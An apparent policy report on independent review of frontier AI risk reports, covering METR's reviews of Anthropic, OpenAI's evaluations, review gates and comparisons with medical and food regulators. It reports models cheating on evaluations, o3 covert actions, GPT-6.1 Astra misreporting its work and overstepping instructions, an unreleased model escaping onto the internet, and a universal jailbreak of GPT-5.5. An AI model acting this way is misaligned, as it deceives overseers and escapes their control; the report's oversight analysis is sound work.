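Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. From March to May, METR reviewed the section containing this argument. It agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had supported it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why, claim by claim.

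| Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Yes | Significant issues |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Yes | Significant issues |
| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Yes | Sufficient |

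Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Anthropic also told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

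Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR repeated Anthropic's miscount in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers. It caught the error during its second review, when it learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. This is a good argument for letting the same reviewer return.

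METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enough to be dangerous. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields.

METR expected Anthropic to say clearly that one respondent had not answered directly, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR assumed both changes in its updated review and dropped one significant issue and one minor one. Most of the remaining objections concerned the survey's design, which Anthropic could not fix by editing the report. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

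METR agreed with Anthropic, but says it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of its own test results and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field.

### What the private version of the August report contained

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, and had very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions.

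For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company sets at a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

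Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

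The criticism is fair because nobody can measure this speedup to two decimal places. METR's own estimate for the autumn ranged from about 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public wording was literally true of Anthropic's central estimate, but only someone with both versions could have seen how much uncertainty it left out.

### Reviews of a method and of a biology chapter

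OpenAI arranged a review at an earlier stage for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. A developer cannot recall such models, so OpenAI first tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, to criticise the method. The reviewers received a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

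According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. OpenAI added a test of whether the model could fix faulty laboratory procedures, using questions it could not have seen in training. It also updated a virology test, clarified what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and separated failures caused by refusals from other failures.

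It turned down three urgent recommendations:

- Give the model many attempts, and keep the best, across all the tests. OpenAI had done this for some and expected little gain from the rest.
- Drop an imperfect test of laboratory procedures from the criteria for judging risk. OpenAI thought that this would leave a gap.
- Compare gpt-oss only with closed models that had not refused to answer.

The reviewers commented before release, so OpenAI could rerun experiments as well as revise the text. But the public could not immediately compare OpenAI's account with a reviewer's. METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up on 23 October, 11 weeks after the release.

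METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said that it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio covered that subject in a pilot review for Anthropic, which had chosen both reviewers. Dividing a risk report among specialists makes sense, but checking some claims, such as whether AI research will be automated before weapons research, requires knowledge of more than one field.

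### Anthropic's external review rule

These reviews were voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes a full external review compulsory if a risk report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", which means that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions.

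Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides on redactions. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust helps choose the company's directors. It can also request a review of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions apply.

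The first condition is already hard to interpret. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the review rule depends on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that its next risk report covers no such model. A critic could reply that the threshold explicitly includes expected progress. The next report is due by February 2027, and Anthropic could settle the matter by commissioning a full review anyway.

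Reviewers must have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Individual reviewers may not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company, and the same restrictions apply to their superiors. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval.

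These rules are stricter than the three conditions in the researchers' open letter, which did not mention personal relationships, but they are weaker on dependence. Anthropic says it should avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI developers, so a firm with a few other clients could pass.

Reviewers answer four questions:

- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
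- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Does the reviewer disagree with any key claims, and why?
- What else could Anthropic do to reduce the risks?

They also assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction matters to their disagreements. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. These terms are better than those METR had for its earlier reviews, which Anthropic could veto, and those SecureBio has now.

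The weakest part of the rule is its timing, because the external reviewers usually start after the executives have decided. The chief executive and the responsible officer approve the risk report, along with any plans to develop or release models that depend on it, before it goes to the board and the Trust. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of that and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. The policy also allows Anthropic to seek informal outside comments before the executives decide.

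METR's past reviews suggest that 30 days is possible but tight.

| Report | Review began | METR published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| Automated research, February report | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 |

METR finished its first draft on Opus 4.6 in two weeks. Anthropic's revisions, METR's second version and Anthropic's check for confidential material took up the rest of the time. A reviewer could meet the deadline by commenting only on the report as received, the version METR recommends to readers anyway.

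Anthropic also plans to commission a separate review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

### The EU scientific panel

Developers chose the reviewers in all these cases. By contrast, the European Commission selects the 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel, who serve renewable two-year terms.

The AI Act requires members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish declarations of interests. Working for an evaluator does not obviously disqualify a member, even if the evaluator needs developers' cooperation, so the declarations will be important for disclosing such ties.

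The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models and on which models pose systemic risk. It can also send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. If the panel needs more information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the developer.

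The panel does not appear to have issued an alert publicly, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models only since August 2026. An alert is also different from a review, and the Act does not require that the panel receive every developer's model report or every evaluation the AI Office buys. The Office could ask for the panel's opinion on a particular report, and its experts would be better placed than METR or SecureBio to criticise the report because they would not need the developer to invite them back.

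### Who checks the evaluators?

Evaluators' own reports on frontier models rarely receive this kind of review, although developers check them before publication. When METR reviews a risk report, it also relies on its own test results, which outsiders have usually not examined.

Some evaluation work does get outside review, but only partially. METR's paper introducing the time horizon went through peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but the review covered the general method and not its later application to each new model. The British government paid SaferAI to review UK AISI's risk assessment methods. Critics such as Witkin examine evaluators' work after publication, but they have access only to public material.

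METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic would have been a good candidate for outside review. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They had far more data than the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey, but their conclusion was a judgement by a small group. An outside expert could have asked, as METR did about the survey, how the group formed its opinions, how much its members disagreed, and whether anyone had changed an answer after discussion.

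METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview Anthropic researchers. A reviewer would need similar access, which Anthropic would have to grant. The 2025 pilot set a small precedent when METR got permission to discuss Apollo's unpublished observations with Apollo.

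## Should decisions wait for an independent scientific review?

So far, reviewers have mostly commented on decisions that a developer had already made, and Anthropic's rule on external review largely keeps that order. A gate would reverse the order by requiring a scientific review to be completed or passed before a decision may take effect.

### Four strengths of gate

| Gate | What must happen before the decision takes effect | What the decision-maker can do after a bad review |
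|---|---|---|
| Advice | The reviewers deliver their opinion | Go ahead without giving a reason |
| Duty to answer | The decision-maker publishes the opinion and a reply | Go ahead and defend the choice in public |
| Fixed wait | A set number of days passes | Go ahead when the time is up |
| Veto | The reviewers approve | Change the plan and ask again |

OpenAI already uses advisory review, the weakest kind, internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The EU's scientific panel is also only advisory, since the Commission may ignore its alerts. A fixed waiting period gives reviewers no more formal power than advice does, but it gives directors, customers and governments time to react to what the reviewers write. A rule could combine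 a waiting period with a duty to answer the reviewers.

Public release is the easiest decision to delay for a review, because it happens on a known date and the developer is about to reveal the model anyway. Any of the four gates could apply to it. Internal use also has a starting date if the developer records when staff first get a model. But a public reply to the review would tell competitors about an unreleased product, so the developer would have to reply to its board or a regulator instead.

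Further training is harder to delay for a review because developers train in many separate runs. A required review would work best just before a very large run, which developers can postpone. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

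Regulators' decisions should face a weaker review requirement. If the European Commission wanted to restrict a model, scientific advice or a duty to respond to reviewers could expose weak reasoning before a company lost its market. A long wait would leave people exposed to a danger the Commission had already found, and a veto would let a scientific panel block the authority accountable for the outcome. A regulator could more safely wait for a review before lifting a restriction. Similarly, a developer should never need a review before it stops a training run or withdraws a model.

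### What reviewers could catch in time

Reviewers can discover that a test did not measure what it was supposed to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. People then checked the runs and found that the model had cheated in some of them, which lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. This was not an outside review, but it shows how much a careful second check can change an estimate.

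Other errors make a model look safer than it is. When UK AISI raised the token budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens and reported the score as the model's limit would understate the model's ability, and a reviewer could notice the problem just by reading the methods.

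Some weaknesses take longer to investigate. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to remove passages that raised the possibility of a test. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A reviewer who sees a low rate of misbehaviour should therefore ask whether the evaluators tried something similar, which takes only minutes. Running the experiment requires unusual access and perhaps weeks of work, and a developer has less reason to do it once the model is on sale.

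Independent review also lets someone other than the client judge the evaluator's work. Without it, a developer that commissions a test also decides whether the result is good enough, and then sells the model. A public agency has a milder version of this problem, since it may not want to admit that it paid for a weak test. Reviewers chosen by neither the developer nor the agency have less at stake.

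A formal review can also put objections on record. In The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees say they warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The Hugging Face incident happened months later. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

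If OpenAI had needed a review that included staff objections, reviewers without a launch date to meet would have read the warning. The executives might still have overruled it, but they would have had to do so on the record. The warning was about how the company ran its tests, though, so reviewers who looked only at the results could have missed its importance.

### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer reported that UK AISI considered it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still offered a version to the general public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users while giving vetted security professionals more freedom.

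In six hours, UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that got past these safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI wrote in the system card that UK AISI could not retest the updated safeguards because of a configuration problem in the version it received. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI also reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That result is good evidence about those attacks, but it doesn't show what UK AISI's experts could have found with another six hours.

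Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concluded that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he noted that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. David Sacks, by contrast, thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The dispute over GPT-5.5 was about a missing retest, and developers' superior knowledge of their own systems does not make up for that.

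UK AISI's finding served as advice, and OpenAI acted on it by changing the safeguards. Under a duty to answer, OpenAI would also have had to explain why it did not wait for the retest. Waiting one week might have allowed a useful retest, because the institute had broken the earlier version quickly. Holding a veto would have been awkward for UK AISI, which has said the science is too young to certify a system as safe.

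### GPT-6.1 Astra

Five months later, OpenAI's own checks stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. One day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model.

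OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can hold back a commercially valuable release because of its own test results. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same over risks that customers would not notice. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions annoys paying customers, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold it back. A safeguard flaw that only an expert attacker could exploit might not reduce sales until someone exploited it. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after a summer of security incidents.

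OpenAI can also change its own standard. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a welcome sign, according to BBC reporting carried in KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. He also said independent regulators should verify safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in the same report that the company wants its models to be safe internally too but has an "extremely high bar" for releasing them to users. An independent review required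 only before public release would not affect the company's standard for internal use.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of waiting for a review is delay. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements already slow its releases, and it wrote in August that stricter security for its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". A further wait could also help competitors abroad.

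The best reply is that a wait before release delays each model but does not necessarily reduce the number of models, because the developer can work on the next one while reviewers read about the last. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders. A 30-day wait would reduce that gap by a sixth to a third, and the loss would not grow with each release. If the wait applied to every American developer, it would also not change their order relative to one another.

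This reply is weaker when the review must finish before internal use, because developers use each model to build the next. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. If review delays staff access to every model by a month, the delays could add up.

The value of waiting depends on how often reviewers prevent a serious mistake and how much that mistake would cost. Suppose that a 30-day wait costs a developer $300 million and that one review in 50 prevents such a mistake. The benefit exceeds the cost if the average mistake would cost more than $15 billion. Few ordinary product updates could do that much damage, but a model that can carry out a major cyberattack might. This is a good reason to require a wait only for models that are clearly more capable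 than their predecessors or have much weaker safeguards.

A second objection is that there are too few reviewers, and that anyone who reviews an evaluation could be running one instead. But reviewing an evaluation takes less work than running one. If six developers each put four models a year through review, and each review took four specialists 15 working days apiece, the 24 reviews would take 1,440 working days, or six or seven people working full-time for a year. Some of them could be statisticians or security researchers who know how to judge evidence but have never built a test for a frontier model. Experts in biological weapons would be harder to find.

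Reviewers could also leak secrets, and a description of a jailbreak that still works is more dangerous than most trade secrets. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for evaluations that need sensitive access. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Reviewers usually need only records of the tests rather than access to the model, which further limits what they could leak. But if only two members of a panel can see the crucial evidence, the others have to trust them.

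A review can also make it unclear who is responsible for an accident. The developer might point to the panel's approval, and the panel might reply that it judged only the evidence it received. A veto makes this worse because the reviewers then share in the decision. It is best to ask the panel only whether the evidence supports particular claims, and to leave the decision and any legal liability with the developer. Some people would still take "reviewed" to mean "safe", so the panel would need to state what it had not examined.

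Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A panel could name the version and safeguards it reviewed and say which changes would make its opinion lapse. The developer would then have to either stop improving its safeguards during the review or accept a second review of the parts it changed.

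The hardest objection is that a review before release may come too late. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, many of its employees already used the version called Sol as their default model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Staff may also work with versions that never refuse requests, which a dishonest insider could misuse. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted its test results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved the safeguards and then redeployed it. A company can therefore withdraw a model it uses internally, but OpenAI did so after the incident.

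California law requires large developers to consider whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model extensively inside the company, but no outsider has to agree. The developers regularly report on internal risks to the governor's emergency services office, where, according to Transformer, a single AI science adviser reviews the reports. The obvious reply to the objection is to hold the outside review before internal use as well. OpenAI's process would allow this, since it already requires an internal safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

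### A 30-day review in three places

The system card for GPT-5.6 is dated 9 July 2026. Suppose that this was also the release date, that the model was ready for staff to use on 1 June, and that OpenAI wanted 38 days of internal use before release. A 30-day review could come at any of three points.

| Placement | Review | Staff start using the model | Release | Harm the review can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
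| Before internal use | 1 June to 1 July | 1 July | 8 August | Harm from use by staff or customers |
| Before release | 9 July to 8 August | 1 June | 8 August | Harm from use by customers, and from staff use after the review |
| After release | 9 July to 8 August | 1 June | 9 July | Harm after 8 August, if OpenAI can restrict or withdraw the model |

If reviewers find a serious fault on the last day of a review held before internal use, staff have not yet used the model. If the review is held before release, staff have already used the model for 68 days by then. If it is held after release, customers have also had the model for 30 days, and some may have built products on it that they do not want to lose. A model that anyone can download cannot be withdrawn, so the findings of a review after release could only be used to warn people and improve the next model.

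OpenAI could avoid most of the delay before release by freezing the model and its safeguards on 9 June and letting the review run alongside internal use. It would then have to leave both unchanged for a month or ask the reviewers to check any changes. The crucial changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards came late, so the reviewers would have had to do a second check.

None of these placements would reliably have prevented the Hugging Face incident in July, which happened while OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of a more capable unreleased model and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. Tests like that produce the evidence reviewers need, so they have to come before the review. To prevent the attack, outsiders would have had to check the isolation of the test environment before the test began. That check might have taken only a few days, and the two employees' warning about monitoring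 would have been directly relevant to it.

A gate before training or testing also needs an early trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model, but this final finding came near the end of development, since OpenAI released the model that same month. OpenAI had said earlier that the model might reach the threshold. The review should start at that earlier warning, even if some models turn out to be less capable than expected.

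Thirty days is a substantial wait at the current pace of releases. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are 77 days apart, so the review would have taken up 39% of that time. But OpenAI voluntarily accepted a similar delay when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The replacement came out nearly two months after that decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the earlier model in October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra.

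### Comparing designs

The cost of a gate depends on how narrowly it applies and what happens when the parties disagree.

| Design | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Review only the claims that carry the decision | Reviewers spend their time where a mistake would matter | They may miss a danger that nobody listed |
| Time limit | The developer can plan its release | Reviewers may have to leave difficult questions open |
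| Panel not chosen by the developer | The developer cannot pick lenient reviewers | Members need time to learn its systems, and someone has to guarantee their access |
| Published dissent | Readers can see that experts disagreed, and why | Members may become more cautious, and some objections may reveal secrets |
| Emergency route | Urgent fixes do not have to wait | Developers may claim an emergency to avoid review |

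The decision on GPT-5.5 depended partly on the claim that the final safeguards would stop ordinary users from getting serious help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's playbook recommends that every evaluation report state the claim it tests, which would make such claims easier to identify. The developer could draw up the list of claims, but the panel should be able to add to it, because a company is unlikely to include the claim it can least support.

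A time limit needs a rule for unfinished reviews. If the developer may go ahead when time runs out, it has a reason to hand over evidence late, so the limit should start only when the panel has the material it requested. If the developer may not go ahead, reviewers can block the decision by taking too long. A strict 30-day limit would have cut short two of METR's three earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports. With fewer claims to cover, those two might have been quicker, but probably also less thorough.

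A public body or a nonprofit with guaranteed funding could choose the panel. This would give the appointing body some of the power over the result, so it should publish the members' names and conflicts of interest unless doing so would endanger them. Members should also come from more than one school of evaluation, because if they all made the same error, the panel would have no dissent to publish.

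Panel members who disagree with the majority could publish their own short opinions instead of compromising. The developer should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not remove criticism. If an objection describes a working attack, the panel could publish the conclusion and send the details to the regulator.

With this design, a fixed wait and a duty to answer seem better than a general veto. Reviewers can often tell whether the evidence supports a claim, but how much risk society should accept is a political question, and few claims about AI have an agreed pass mark. A veto could still make sense for a narrow, testable requirement, such as a rule that the release version must block every serious jailbreak already found.

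The emergency route should always be open for restricting a model or repairing its safeguards. Developers might also want to use it to release a model early, for example so that security teams can fix dangerous software flaws before attackers find them. A regulator could allow early release to a small group of vetted users for 30 days while the panel finishes its work. A developer that wanted to sell the model more widely would still have to wait. Even this limited access would carry some risk, because attackers sometimes pose as defenders.

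## Where do comparisons with medicine, food safety and banking fail?

People who want more oversight of AI often point to fields such as medicine, food safety and banking. Outside scientists advise governments on medicines and food, and bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks. Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, and Anthropic says the METR staff in its offices are like resident bank examiners. This table compares four established arrangements with METR's work at Anthropic.

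| Arrangement | Who asks for the work | Who examines the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE (medicines, England) | The government and NICE | Academic groups under contract, then an independent committee | NICE, whose positive recommendations oblige the health service to pay |
| EFSA (food, EU) | Mostly the European Commission | Staff and contractors, then a panel of outside scientists | The Commission and national governments |
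| FDA advisory committees (medicines, US) | The FDA | The FDA's scientists, then the committee | The FDA |
| Resident bank examiners (US) | The bank supervisor | Examiners inside the bank and specialists at the supervisor | The supervisor |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic |

### NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments England's National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. Another regulator licenses medicines, so NICE mainly assesses whether a treatment's benefits justify its price. Its manual, last updated in March 2026, describes how it does this (NICE, 2022).

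An appraisal starts with a scope, which states the exact question and which companies, doctors and patient groups can comment on. The company then submits most of the evidence, and an outside academic group looks for weaknesses in it. The group can revise the company's economic model or build its own. A standing committee considers the company's evidence and the group's critique, hears from clinical experts and patients, and makes a recommendation. If it recommends a treatment, NHS bodies have to fund it, normally within three months.

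The company pays for the trials, so the public pays only to check them. NICE's *External Assessment Group Framework* (2024) put the total value of the contracts for this and related work at £2.1 million, and let organisations bid together if none could do all the work alone. An older NICE glossary describes a national research programme hiring the academic groups. Under either arrangement, the company does not choose its reviewer, whereas Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports.

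### EFSA

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives scientific advice to the EU's institutions. About two thirds of its work concerns companies' products, according to *Recruitment errors* (2017), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. A company that wants to sell a new additive, for example, submits studies it has paid for. EFSA's staff and contractors check the studies and draft an opinion, which a panel of outside scientists adopts. The European Commission and national governments then decide whether to authorise the product, and they can consider more than the science.

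Critics of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) have mostly attacked its choice of scientists. In 2013 Corporate Europe Observatory found that almost 60% of EFSA's experts had direct or indirect financial interests in companies whose products EFSA assessed. In 2017 it found such interests among 46% of 211 experts, and direct conflicts among more than a quarter. EFSA called the figures misleading and accused the group of chasing headlines, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017).

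EFSA and Corporate Europe Observatory disagreed partly about what counts as a conflict of interest. EFSA's *Trusted science* explains that experts declare their interests and EFSA then decides whether each one is a conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks that normally no experts should have such interests. Its count shows how common the ties were but does not show that they changed any opinion.

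Declarations can also be incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflicts of interest scandals at EFSA* describes a panel member who had to leave in 2014 after a specialist news site found €50,000 of undeclared income from a food company. EFSA now checks a sample of declarations twice a year. It published an evaluation that described the system as "robust", and it tightened its policy again in June 2024.

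The dispute continues. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, reports that almost half of the 16 members of a newly appointed panel on such crops help develop them, and that five have applied for related patents. These scientists probably understand the crops better than most of their critics, but a panel can hear from them as witnesses without giving them a vote. An AI review panel could treat developers' engineers the same way.

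### FDA advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Its own scientists analyse the company's data, and it can ask an advisory committee for an opinion. Committees normally meet in public. They hear from the company, the FDA's scientists and members of the public, then usually vote on a question the FDA has written, but the FDA does not have to follow the result.

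The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually follows its advisory committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes that could be compared. When a committee supported a new drug, the FDA eventually approved it 97% of the time. When a committee opposed one, the FDA still approved it in a third of cases, but the median wait was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable vote. Companies may have produced better evidence during the longer wait, so many of these approvals may not have simply overruled the advisers, although the FDA rarely asked the committee to review the drug again.

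Agreement between the FDA and its advisers also does not prove that the advisers influenced the decision. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, predicted what it would do anyway, or served on a committee that the agency had organised to favour its preferred decision. The FDA has room to shape committees because many members are temporary. They made up half of the 1,315 participants in meetings from 2017 to 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. But the study found no statistically significant difference between temporary and permanent members in how often their recommendations matched the FDA's actions.

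The FDA went against its advisers in three of seven votes (43%) in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since one fewer disagreement would have cut the 2025 share to 29%.

The fall in the number of FDA advisory committee meetings is clearer. Daval and colleagues counted 50 in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said he did not think committees were needed for individual drugs, according to BioSpace. Manalac reported in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (2026) that no drug committee met between July 2025 and the end of April 2026. FDA (2026) has since announced a national campaign to recruit members. An AI developer free to decide when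 to seek review could also stop seeking it, and would have more to gain from stopping than the FDA does.

### Financial ties and votes

FDA advisory committees have produced thousands of recorded votes by people whose financial ties are known, and AI evaluation has no comparable record. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members with financial interests only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and members who served on advisory boards only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

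Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to vote in its favour. This supports letting AI evaluators work with several rival developers, because an evaluator with only one client may be more inclined to please it. But the evidence is indirect, and companies may recruit advisers who already like their products, in which case the tie would not have caused the vote.

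In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that financial ties were linked to members' votes. The link was much stronger among members of the public who spoke at meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. A review panel for AI should therefore ask both its members and its witnesses about their financial interests.

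### The peptide votes

In July 2026 an FDA committee considered whether pharmacies that mix customised medicines should be allowed to make seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of healing injuries or losing weight. None of the seven was an approved drug, and the FDA's scientists recommended against all of them, according to AP's *FDA reviews peptide injections favored by RFK Jr. and wellness influencers* (2026).

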